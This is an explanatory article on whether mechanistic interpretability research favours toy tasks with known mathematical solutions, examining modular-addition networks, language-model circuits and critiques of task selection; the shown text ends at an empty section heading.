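# Selection bias toward tasks with known mathematical solutions in reverse-engineering neural networks

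## What is the worry about studying tasks whose answers are already known?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a set of examples. People design the procedure and choose the examples, but nobody chooses the final weights, and reading them doesn't directly show how the network turns an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability, or reverse engineering, is the effort to work that out from the weights and the intermediate numbers the network produces as it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces much of this work to the hope that it will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

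Reverse-engineering has gone furthest on toy tasks, small artificial problems with exact rules. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. Toy tasks are convenient because a researcher can train the network on a single graphics processor, knows the right answer to every possible question, and can check a proposed explanation against all of them. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Eric Michaud of MIT compares one such set-up to a model organism, like the fruit flies or mice that biologists study in place of something harder.

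People could also solve all of these tasks long before any network did, and could describe the solutions in mathematics they had learned at school or university. Researchers may have succeeded in understanding these networks because they picked the easiest ones to understand, or they may have seen familiar mathematics inside them partly because they already knew it.

### A network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 100 + 50 comes to 37. The team trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

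The input consists of three symbols: *a*, *b* and an equals sign. The 113 possible numbers are represented as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input marks 6 as the successor of 5. A first table of weights assigns each symbol a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. An attention layer then mixes the embeddings of *a* and *b* into one list at the position of the equals sign. Each of 512 neurons computes its own weighted sum of that list and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A last set of weights converts the 512 neuron outputs into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest logit, which should be 37 when the inputs are 100 and 50.

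The network has a little over 200,000 weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Its activations, the numbers it computes from an input using those weights, change with each input. They include the outputs of the 512 neurons. Training lowers the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct answer.

Several of the best-known case studies began from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. When they trained a network on division modulo 97, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do the same on unseen examples.

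### What an explanation contains and how researchers test it

A network that gets all 12,769 sums right could be using any procedure that yields the right sums, so its accuracy does not show how it works. A reverse-engineered account has to explain what the embeddings represent about *a* and *b*, what the attention layer and the neurons compute from that, and why the last set of weights gives the correct answer the highest logit. Nanda and colleagues' account, in which addition becomes rotation about a circle, covers each stage and gives a formula for most of the individual neurons.

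Researchers test such an account mainly by interfering with the network. They can overwrite its activations with values calculated from the account and see whether it still works. When Nanda and colleagues did this for 433 of the 512 neurons, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Researchers can also remove part of the network, which is called ablation. According to the account, ten weighted combinations of the neurons' activations carry the answer. The loss fell by half when the team kept only those ten, and rose to 5.27 when they removed only those ten. That is worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of about 4.73.

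A third kind of test uses the account to predict mistakes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They predicted that if one network used the procedure they suspected, it should have trouble with pairs whose difference *a* − *b* took certain values. The full network makes no such mistakes because it runs several imperfect copies of the procedure in parallel, so the team reduced its embeddings to a single two-dimensional component, leaving one copy. Accuracy fell to zero at particular differences. When they did the same to a second network, which they had inferred used a different procedure, accuracy did not depend on the difference. This test is demanding because a vague account of what a network does will seldom predict which inputs it gets wrong.

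### Function, algorithm and vocabulary

The answer to a task can be "already known" in several senses. The researcher may know the correct output for every input, as with the function *a* + *b* modulo 113. The researcher may know an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that the network might be using. Or the mathematical concepts needed to describe the procedure may exist, though nobody has predicted the procedure itself.

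Knowing the function a network is trained on does not mean knowing an algorithm the network might use to compute it. Anyone can compute *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 with pencil and paper, but that method is a poor guide to what a network might do when it receives the numbers as unrelated symbols. (On this task, the networks of Power and colleagues only memorised their training examples, even when given 95% of the table.) Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) ran into this difficulty in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* when they moved on from modular addition. They write that exact analysis of other operations would be challenging because not all of them have analytical algorithms, so they used summary measures of how regular the weights were.

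Researchers can also explain a network's mechanism without identifying the function it computes. Stephen Casper, a critic of the field's reliance on toy tasks, describes such a case in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. In a contest, Casper asked for the hidden rule that a transformer used to sort pairs of numbers into two classes. The researchers who took up the problem explained how the network worked but did not give the rule, and Casper accepted this as a solution "with some reservations".

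Researchers can have the vocabulary to describe an algorithm before they know the algorithm itself. One of the procedures Zhong and colleagues found for modular addition was, as far as they knew, new, so nobody could have looked for it by name. But it could be written using sines, cosines and absolute values, so the team already had the function and the vocabulary and lacked only the algorithm.

Researchers can miss a pattern even when the mathematics for describing it already exists, if they don't think to use it. This happened with multiplication modulo 113. Earlier analysts looked for a few strong periodic patterns in the embeddings of networks trained on this task, as in networks trained on addition, but reported that every frequency was present at once. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) attributes that result to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. Every number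 from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so each can be labeled by its exponent. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and gets the label 4, while 17 is the remainder when 3⁵ is divided by 113 and gets the label 5. Multiplying two numbers then amounts to adding their labels. None of the 512 neurons in Nguyen's network responded mainly at a single frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 did when the numbers were ordered by label, and four frequencies then dominated the embeddings.

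The relabelling is textbook number theory, and Power and colleagues had already pointed out in their 2022 paper that it makes the two operations equivalent for a network. The people who analysed multiplication therefore knew the function and had the right concepts available, yet some of them still mistook an orderly network for a disorderly one.

### Selection bias: how often can people understand a network?

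Studying tasks with known solutions raises two worries, and evidence that settles one may not settle the other. The first is selection bias, which means drawing conclusions about all cases from cases that somebody picked or published because they were likely to succeed. Here it distorts estimates of how often people can understand a trained network, and it can do so even if every published account is correct.

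How much the choice of task matters depends largely on what a case study claims. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* presents its result, in the conference abstract, as a demonstration that people can fully reverse engineer trained networks. One sound example is enough to establish that, however the team chose it. A claim about the share of networks that people can reverse engineer needs a sample, and the choice of examples then matters a great deal. The team did not make this larger claim, and they noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures applied to small networks on one task.

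Selection can enter when researchers choose a task, when they choose which trained network to study, and when they decide whether a half-finished analysis is worth publishing. The available figures concern the second choice. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers on modular addition, varying their width and the strength of their attention layers, and checked whether the embeddings formed circles, the only arrangement that earlier papers had reported. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, 34% had circular embeddings. The figures were about 10%, 12% and 6% for networks with two, three and four layers. Quanta Magazine reported that roughly 40% of the solutions were varieties of the two procedures the team could describe, and that the team had not deciphered the rest. When a network uses one of those two, co-author Ziming Liu told the magazine, "it just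 happens that it finds something we humans can interpret".

The 34% figure comes from networks whose architecture was deliberately varied, so it would differ for networks of a standard design. Someone who tries harder may also decipher some of the remaining solutions, as happened with modular multiplication. Still, a reader who knew only the earlier papers would have guessed a figure near 100%, even if everything in those papers was true.

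Choice of task is harder to quantify. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do. Researchers also tend to reuse the same few examples. Modular addition is one of the eight replication tasks in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate interpretability research.

The case for selection bias would be stronger if the success rate dropped when someone other than the analyst picked the task, or when the analyst drew networks at random from a large batch. It would also be stronger if records showed many abandoned attempts, or if researchers produced complete accounts when they already knew an algorithm for the task and only partial ones otherwise. The case would be weaker if teams fixed a list of tasks in advance, reported every outcome, and succeeded about as often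 as the published record suggests.

### Confirmation bias: is this particular account right?

Confirmation bias means reading evidence as support for what one already expects. In this field, the expectation is a familiar piece of mathematics, and an individual explanation shaped by it may be wrong or incomplete even if each step is done competently. For example, a researcher who expects periodic patterns uses a tool that detects them, finds some, builds an explanation from them and tests the parts of the network that the explanation mentions. *Unboxing the Black Box* identifies separating faithful explanations from "human-imposed narratives" as a key challenge for the field.

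A wrong account of a network can still match its outputs fairly well. Zhong and colleagues took the network they had cut down to a single component and measured how well two formulas matched its logits, one derived from the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described and the other from the newly found procedure. The new formula accounted for 99% of the variation, and the familiar one accounted for 75% even though the network was not using the procedure behind it. An analyst who knew only the familiar formula could easily have attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

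An incomplete explanation is a milder fault and probably a more common one. The formulas of Nanda and colleagues did not describe 79 of their network's 512 neurons well. Barez and colleagues write that a mechanism sufficient for the behaviour on the tested examples may still miss redundant pathways or edge cases, and that several competing explanations can fit every observation made so far. They give the example of networks trained on group operations, such as combining permutations, where later teams twice judged the existing explanation incomplete.

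Evidence about confirmation bias comes from the individual network. The worry is stronger if a rival account fits the same network better, if much of the behaviour stays unexplained, or if the same analysis also finds the pattern researchers expected in a network known to work differently. An account is more credible if it predicts errors that nobody had looked for, if the network keeps working after researchers remove everything the account doesn't cover, or if a second team reaches the same account without having seen it. Knowing the function helps with all of these checks. Zhong and colleagues, for example, could test their prediction on all 3,481 pairs modulo 59. But this knowledge doesn't address selection bias, because a known function is one of the reasons researchers choose such tasks.

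## Which tasks have been fully reverse-engineered, and why those?

Beyond toy networks, researchers have mostly explained circuits, the parts of a larger network responsible for a particular behaviour. Nearly all the toy tasks and behaviours they have explained have short, exact descriptions, and several of the researchers have written that they looked for such tasks.

### The best-known case studies

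Most of the whole-network accounts concern modular arithmetic or its generalisation to groups. A group is a set with a reversible rule for combining any two of its elements, such as the permutations of five objects. Other small algorithmic tasks serve mainly as exercises. In *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series from Northeastern University's Bau Lab, solvers try to work out the algorithm a small trained network uses. One network outputs the largest number in a list and another counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten, both tasks for which any programmer could write ordinary code.

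Work on circuits began with image recognition. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues explained how part of a vision network detects curves. Early neurons respond to short edges, and later ones combine them. Elhage, Olsson and colleagues then described induction heads in language models. An attention head is a unit that moves information from one position in a text to another, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. This helps a model spell a long surname it has already read once.

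In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They traced this behavior to 26 attention heads in seven groups, which together find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, the team describes using this account to mislead the model. When they added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. They also acknowledge in the post that much is missing from the explanation, which does not cover individual weights.

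Researchers often test new methods on two other language-model circuits. The greater-than circuit lets GPT-2 small complete a span of years with an end date later than the start date. The docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023, predicts the next argument name in the description attached to a Python function. The search algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* rediscovered all five types of component in the greater-than circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that the docstring circuit passed a test for superfluous parts, but that two of the published circuits in the study could lose 20% of their connections and still approximate the model about as well.

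Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network itself to make it easier to interpret. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team wrote 20 tasks for these models and traced three of the resulting circuits by hand.

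The table below shows what researchers knew before they examined each network, and how much of the network or behaviour they then explained.

| Task | Function known? | Algorithm known? | Vocabulary known? | How complete is the account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes | Nanda did not expect the one he found | Yes: sines and cosines | Whole network, with poor formulas for 79 of 512 neurons |
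| Addition modulo 59 (Zhong and colleagues) | Yes | One of the two procedures found | Yes: sines, cosines, absolute values | Close fit for some networks; many others undeciphered |
| Multiplication modulo 113 (Nguyen) | Yes | Yes, from textbook number theory | Yes: powers and remainders | A regular pattern in 496 of 512 neurons |
| Combining elements of a group | Yes | No | Yes: group theory | Disputed; later teams twice judged it incomplete |
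| Largest number in a list (Bau Lab) | Yes | Yes, for ordinary programs | Yes | Left to the solvers |
| Number of distinct symbols (Bau Lab) | Yes | Yes, for ordinary programs | Yes | Left to the solvers |
| Detecting curves in images | Roughly | Yes: edges first, then curves | Yes: geometry | Thorough for one part of a large network |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction heads) | Simple once noticed | Yes, once noticed | Yes | Direct evidence in small models, mostly correlations in large ones |
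| Indirect objects (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, for fixed sentence patterns | A simple heuristic | Yes | 26 attention heads, with acknowledged gaps |
| Greater-than, for years | Yes | Yes: compare two numbers | Yes | Main types of component |
| Next argument name in a docstring | Yes | Yes: copy the next name | Yes | A circuit that passed one test for superfluous parts |
| Closing a string (Gao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes: match the opening mark | Yes | Every connection in a small circuit |
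| Closing a nested list (Gao and colleagues) | Yes | A different one | Yes: averages and thresholds | Main steps, enough to predict two kinds of error |
| Set or string variable (Gao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes: look up the earlier value | Yes | Two-step outline |

All 14 rows have "yes" in the vocabulary column, so they provide no evidence about how well people could reverse-engineer a network whose procedure needed mathematics that nobody had developed.

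The algorithm column varies, but a known algorithm did not reliably lead to a fuller account. Researchers explained most of the addition network without expecting the algorithm they found, but they only partly explained how networks handle indirect objects and variable types, where the procedures were obvious. Network size seems to matter more, since the fullest explanations are of toy networks and deliberately simplified ones. This is a weak test because the cases are famous ones, not a random sample.

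Some entries for language models also describe less than a full algorithm. A circuit can be a list of components that matter for a task, and the list may not be specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one circuit-finding method selected identical sets of components for identifying indirect objects and for Boolean logic in Google's Gemma-2 models. When the circuits consisted of individual neurons, they barely overlapped between tasks, except for two closely related question-answering tasks.

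### Twenty Python tasks and three explanations

In each of Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, it must write "in" or a colon depending on whether a loop began with "for" or "while". In others, it must copy a variable's name, swap two variables or indent a line correctly. The rules of Python determine nearly all of these choices. In one exception, the model guesses from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it.

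The team used an automatic procedure to find the smallest circuit that performed each task to a fixed standard. Averaged over the whole suite of tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. The human explanations cover only three tasks, which the team picked for "their apparent simplicity", and each explanation took about a day of a researcher's work.

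The researchers were most confident about the string task, whose circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer detects quotation marks and records whether each is single or double. An attention head in a later layer then attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The researchers were "reasonably confident" about nested lists. For variable types, they believed the model copies the variable's name to the place where its value first appears, then uses the name to find that place again.

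Knowing the task in advance helped the team trace the circuits. The main components of the string circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used nine of them. The team was optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without examples of the task. They thought this would probably be difficult for nested lists, where the main components had 283 connections and secondary ones added another 1,217. They had similar doubts about variable types.

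*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from single weights instead of hand-picked tasks and tests whether each weight has an explanation that passes two checks. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had such an explanation, but this was not true of the dense models. This approach reduces selection by task but still selects by network, because the models people use are dense. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to match a dense one.

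### Why researchers chose these tasks

Nanda has described work on algorithmic tasks as interpretability "on easy mode". The networks take little compute to train and are easy to check on every input. Each network usually does only one thing, and the researcher knows the best solution in advance. Nanda suggested that people looking for their own task try the easy problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises.

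Nanda later wrote that he had "semi-accidentally" picked a great problem for the modular addition paper. People already cared about grokking for other reasons, and a small model on a clean task made reverse engineering "unusually easy". He thought some readers overrated the particular algorithm. In advice to other researchers, he guessed that the trigonometry would not carry over to other problems, but that some of the insights and the general approach would.

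Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did their work, published its criteria when it asked the public to suggest more behaviours of GPT-2 small. A good candidate had to follow a simple heuristic, ideally one that could be written as a Python function. Examples included forming an acronym from the capital letters of an organisation's name and numbering the next citation in a text correctly. The IOI paper was still forthcoming, so we can't tell from the request whether the team had its heuristic before it began that analysis. For the next round, however, Redwood asked for the heuristic before anyone had found the circuit.

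*Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object* gives a practical reason for preferring such tasks. Researchers can generate many prompts that differ in one respect, such as the order of the names, which makes it easier to tell what an intervention has changed. The team also expected a task with distinct steps to use distinct parts of the model, whereas a loose statistical heuristic might be spread across many parts. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability" because they were studying behaviours they could already see clearly, and they wrote that the IOI task was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general.

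### Casper's objection

In 2023 Casper criticized the field in general for its choice of tasks. He argued that the papers on curve detectors, induction heads, indirect objects and modular addition did not explain how their authors had selected the task, and that all the tasks had simple solutions, which made it unrealistically easy to think of hypotheses about the mechanism. But engineers use deep learning for problems where nobody can write down a solution, so Casper expected failures in advanced AI systems to have complicated causes. Success on simple tasks would then be weak evidence that the same methods could find those failures. He also wrote that the papers made fairly compelling cases for their explanations, so his objection is mainly to how the tasks were selected and less to whether the explanations are correct.

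The complaint that papers don't explain their choice of task was fair, but it is weaker now. The companion post on indirect objects already discussed the choice at length, and Gao and colleagues later listed all 20 of their tasks and explained how they had picked three. These disclosures confirm that researchers select tasks for being easy, but they don't include how many other tasks the researchers tried and dropped. We would need that number to assess Casper's further suggestion that some results might in effect be p-hacked, meaning picked out of many attempts because they happened to work. Casper also set two challenges in which the analysts did not choose the task.

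The right hypothesis was very easy to think of for curve detectors because, as Casper notes, the network builds curves from edges exactly as one would expect. It was harder for modular addition, where Nanda did not expect the network to use trigonometry and one of the procedures that Zhong and colleagues found was apparently new.

Nested lists are an intermediate case. A programmer would track nesting depth by adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. The sparse model instead averages an opening-bracket signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. From this, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list twice. They also correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out a closing bracket, a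 mistake that dense models of similar ability also made. The researchers found a procedure that few people would have written, although the simple task and familiar concepts probably made it easier to find.

Casper also pointed out that a task can be simpler than its name suggests. Suppose the model must complete a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair to someone. Choosing the name that appears only once gives Alice, but the right answer is Charlie, and Casper found that GPT-2 small gets it right. The published circuit therefore explains how the model handles certain sentence patterns, but not the rest of its ability to identify indirect objects.

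The claim that problems with simple solutions do not need deep learning is hard to dispute as advice to engineers. *Multilevel Interpretability* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) makes the similar point that people usually build a network because they have no algorithm for the problem, so researchers cannot know which algorithm to look for inside it. It treats the simple mathematical tasks used to study grokking as an exception. Casper co-authored the paper, so it is not independent support.

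However, a network trained on a hard problem also learns to solve many easy ones. A model that writes Python has to match quotation marks, and one that writes ordinary prose has to keep track of names. Simple behaviours are therefore part of what large models do, even if they are not why people build them.

The last step of the argument depends on the prediction that serious failures will not have simple causes. The bracket mistake is a small counterexample, since it had a simple explanation and dense models made it too, but the models were weak and the task was harmless. Casper could still be right about deception and the other behaviours that most worry safety researchers, because none of the 14 case studies involves one.

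### In defence of toy tasks

One commenter on Casper's series replied that solving toy problems has often led to scientific theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed, but doubted that the same was true of interpretability. Its toy problems seemed to him fundamentally easier than its real ones, and after six years of work on circuits he saw no clear trend towards tools that could compete in engineering.

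An example from neuroscience partly supports the commenter. As He and colleagues recount, computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning, a method that learns from errors in its predictions of reward, mainly to solve planning problems. It later proved a good description of how animals learn, and researchers found groups of neurons that encode the prediction error. A known algorithm can therefore describe a system that nobody designed. But that discovery built on more than a century of experiments on animal behaviour. He and colleagues think that interpretability researchers often give too little attention to the equivalent work of carefully establishing what a model does before looking for the mechanism.

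Toy tasks also let researchers study one difficulty at a time. Nanda recommends reducing a confusing phenomenon to the smallest setting that still shows it, reverse-engineering the network, and then checking whether the lesson holds elsewhere. For grokking, this work revealed that the part of the network that solves the task in general grew gradually while performance on unseen sums still looked flat, which researchers could not have seen from accuracy alone. Any claim that the lesson is general depends on the final check, which is more convincing on networks that nobody picked for being easy.

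A more practical defence is that researchers need to test their methods where they already know the answer. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience techniques to a microprocessor whose design was fully known. The techniques produced plausible stories that missed how the chip worked, which people could see only by comparing them with the design. Most toy networks are less helpful for this than the chip, because researchers know the function but have to discover the algorithm. For example, when an automatic method rediscovers the greater-than circuit, its result matches an earlier analysis done by hand, but both may have missed the same things.

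None of this requires toy tasks to dominate the field. Casper supported exploratory work but objected to its taking up most of the effort. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field but urges researchers to analyse problems that matter "rather than choosing only toy problems". Potts and colleagues suggest studying how deployed models behave and letting the most common or troublesome behaviours guide the choice of problem, so that researchers rely less on their own preferences.

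### The attempts nobody published

No survey appears to have counted the analyses that researchers started and abandoned. *Unboxing the Black Box* counts publications, and its search of one database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found 23 for 2024. It notes that such databases miss much of the field's work because it appears on blogs and forums. Abandoned projects are even less likely to turn up in such a search.

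*The Story is Not the Science* measures a different kind of failure. In over 90% of the tasks it examined, the research output had at least one reproducibility problem, often because the code did not run properly. The outputs came from both people and AI agents, but all were finished enough to evaluate.

The closest thing to a register of attempts may be *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a public spreadsheet of the problems in a long list that Nanda compiled. It has columns for existing work, people currently working on a problem and whether they want help, but no obvious place to record an abandoned attempt.

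Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) examined experiments from a social science research programme that had a record of every study it ran. Studies that found no effect were 40 percentage points less likely to be published than those with strong results, and 60 points less likely to be written up. A published record can therefore differ substantially from the work behind it, although these figures do not transfer directly to interpretability, where failing to understand a network may only mean that the analyst stopped too early.

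Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Gao and colleagues released their models and the circuits they had isolated, so another team could draw several of the 17 remaining tasks at random, spend a fixed time on each and report every outcome. A team could do the same with an ordinary language model, using Redwood's list of candidate behaviours.

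## Did researchers already know the algorithm they found for modular addition?

The researchers who studied the network that adds modulo 113 already knew the right answer to every sum, but it is less clear whether they also knew the algorithm. The researcher who found it says he did not expect it, while others have argued that it is the natural way to do the task. Later teams have revised the description so heavily that one of them doubts the original version occurs in trained networks.

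### How the Clock adds two numbers

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating around it. Zhong and colleagues later named this the Clock, because people use the same idea to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

For a modulus *p* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, each number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and 2π is a full turn. Counting from 0 to *p* goes round the circle *k* times. The embedding stores the position of *a* as two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Nanda explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) that the embedding is a lookup table, so the network only has to memorise 113 values of each cosine and sine wave.

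The attention layer and the neurons then combine the two positions. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A full turn returns to the starting point, so this is already the sum modulo *p*, and the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

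The last set of weights scores each candidate answer *c* by turning back through the angle *wc*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

If *c* is correct, the turns cancel and the score is cos(0) = 1, the largest possible value. Every other candidate scores less. The network adds each candidate's scores over several frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

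For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With *k* = 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The two identities turn these into (−0.22, 0.97), the point at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The candidates then score as follows.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
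| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 1 and 2 together | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| *k* = 1, 2 and 3 together | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer, 2, scores 1.00 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. Adding a second frequency brings the totals to 2.00 and 0.40, because the numbers go round the second circle twice and 1 and 3 are no longer next to 2. Extra frequencies matter far more at modulus 113, where the runner-up at any single frequency scores 0.998.

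### The evidence for the Clock, and its weakest step

Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial weight in the network's embedding, and later parts of the network relied on five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The small number matters because any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network means little by itself.

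If the account is right, each of the ten combinations of neurons that carry the answer should be proportional to the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) at one of the five frequencies. This explained between 93% and 98% of each combination's variation. For frequency 14, one combination was 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), which is close to the identity, where the two coefficients are equal and opposite.

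The network produces about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer. A formula with only five adjustable numbers, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of their variation. When the team removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. Using the formula in place of the real logits reduced the loss from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, but the network was already almost perfect. The damage from removing the five frequencies is better evidence that the network depends on them.

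The team reports broadly similar results for other depths, moduli and amounts of training data. The frequencies vary between networks, and Nanda described the choice as basically arbitrary.

The weakest part of the account is how the network multiplies. In the AXRP interview, Nanda said that multiplying the wave for *a* by the wave for *b* was the hard part of the algorithm and that everything else was really easy. A neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero, so it can't multiply them directly. The team fitted formulas to the measured outputs of individual neurons, using a constant, the waves for *a* and *b*, and their products. The formulas fit well, which shows that the outputs contain these products, but more than one procedure could have produced them.

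Nanda also said that some of the interventions are unusual. The team ran every pair of inputs through the network, collected the neurons' outputs in one large table, and removed patterns from the whole table. Nobody could do this to a network during a single calculation, and he thought it was reasonable to object to it.

### How Nanda found the algorithm

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Tom Lieberum built a minimal version of the task and noticed that the network's internal values were surprisingly periodic, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. He told AXRP that this took a week and a half of staring at them, then another week or two of refinement, and that the algorithm was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He has also said he did nothing to encourage the network to learn it.

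This is one researcher's recollection, given after the work had succeeded, and nobody wrote down a prediction beforehand. But it fits the paper's description of who did what, and it suggests that Nanda did not start out looking for a trigonometric algorithm, which makes the simplest form of confirmation bias unlikely.

Two earlier papers on grokking had provided hints, however, in plots where the embeddings of a modular addition network formed a circle. Once Lieberum had noticed the periodicity, the obvious next tool was the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of sines and cosines. From then on, researchers would describe whatever they found in those terms.

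Nanda also knew of a researcher at DeepMind who had found the same algorithm independently, and he concluded that people working on the problem could reasonably converge on it. At least one person reportedly found it by asking how they would solve the task if they were a transformer. If so, someone could have predicted the algorithm by thinking about the task and the architecture. That makes the discovery less surprising but the account more credible, since this reasoning and the reverse-engineering of the network could easily have led to different answers.

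Daniel Filan, the interviewer, said the algorithm made a lot of sense to him once he had seen it. Nanda agreed that it now seemed obvious to him.

### Is it the natural way to add?

The argument that the algorithm is natural starts with the form of the input. For addition modulo 7, the network receives the number 5 as a list of seven entries, with a 1 in the position for 5 and zeros everywhere else. This is called one-hot encoding.

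Adding 5 and 4 then means combining a spike at 5 and a spike at 4 into a spike at 2, an operation called convolution. The entry at position *t* of the new list is the sum, over every *s*, of the first list's entry at *t* − *s* times the second list's entry at *s*. Here only the entry at *t* = 2 is nonzero.

The Fourier transform turns any convolution into ordinary multiplication at each frequency, and it is essentially the only change of coordinates that does this for all convolutions. Applied to a spike at *a*, it gives cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and the multiplication at each frequency is the pair of identities in the Clock. The last row of the table above shows the complete version, with all three frequencies. Every wrong answer scores exactly −0.50 and the right one scores 3.00, so the result is a spike at 2 on a flat background. Programmers already used the same method to multiply very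 large numbers quickly, by treating their digits as lists. On this view, anyone who thought of the inputs as spikes could have written the algorithm down.

One objection is that this argument is hindsight. It appeared more than nine months after Nanda first published the algorithm, and it would be stronger if somebody had used it to predict the procedure of a network that nobody had examined. A defender can reply that mathematical explanations often begin with an unexplained observation and lead to predictions only later. The independent discovery at DeepMind also slightly supports the defence.

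Another objection is that the argument also applies to ordinary addition, which is a convolution too when the inputs are spikes. Yet a network could do ordinary addition without waves, by placing the numbers along a line and adding their sizes. The two tasks are less different than they seem, because ordinary addition is modular addition with a modulus larger than any sum. But Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition itself arranged their embeddings in lines or more complicated curves, so the form of the input evidently does not force a network to use circles.

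The argument also leaves out much of what a reverse-engineered account has to contain. It does not explain why a network would use only five of the 56 frequencies. The likely reason is that the right answer only has to get the highest score, and a few frequencies are enough for that. The argument does not explain how neurons that cannot multiply directly would carry out the multiplication, either.

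The function was therefore known, and so were the sines, cosines and Fourier transform used to describe the algorithm, which are all far older than neural networks. Mathematicians and programmers also knew the algorithm as a way of computing convolutions, but Nanda did not have it in mind as something a network might do.

That is fairly reassuring about confirmation bias, but selection bias is still a concern because existing mathematics could handle modular addition unusually well, whether or not anyone had noticed this before the analysis began.

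### Adding without multiplying

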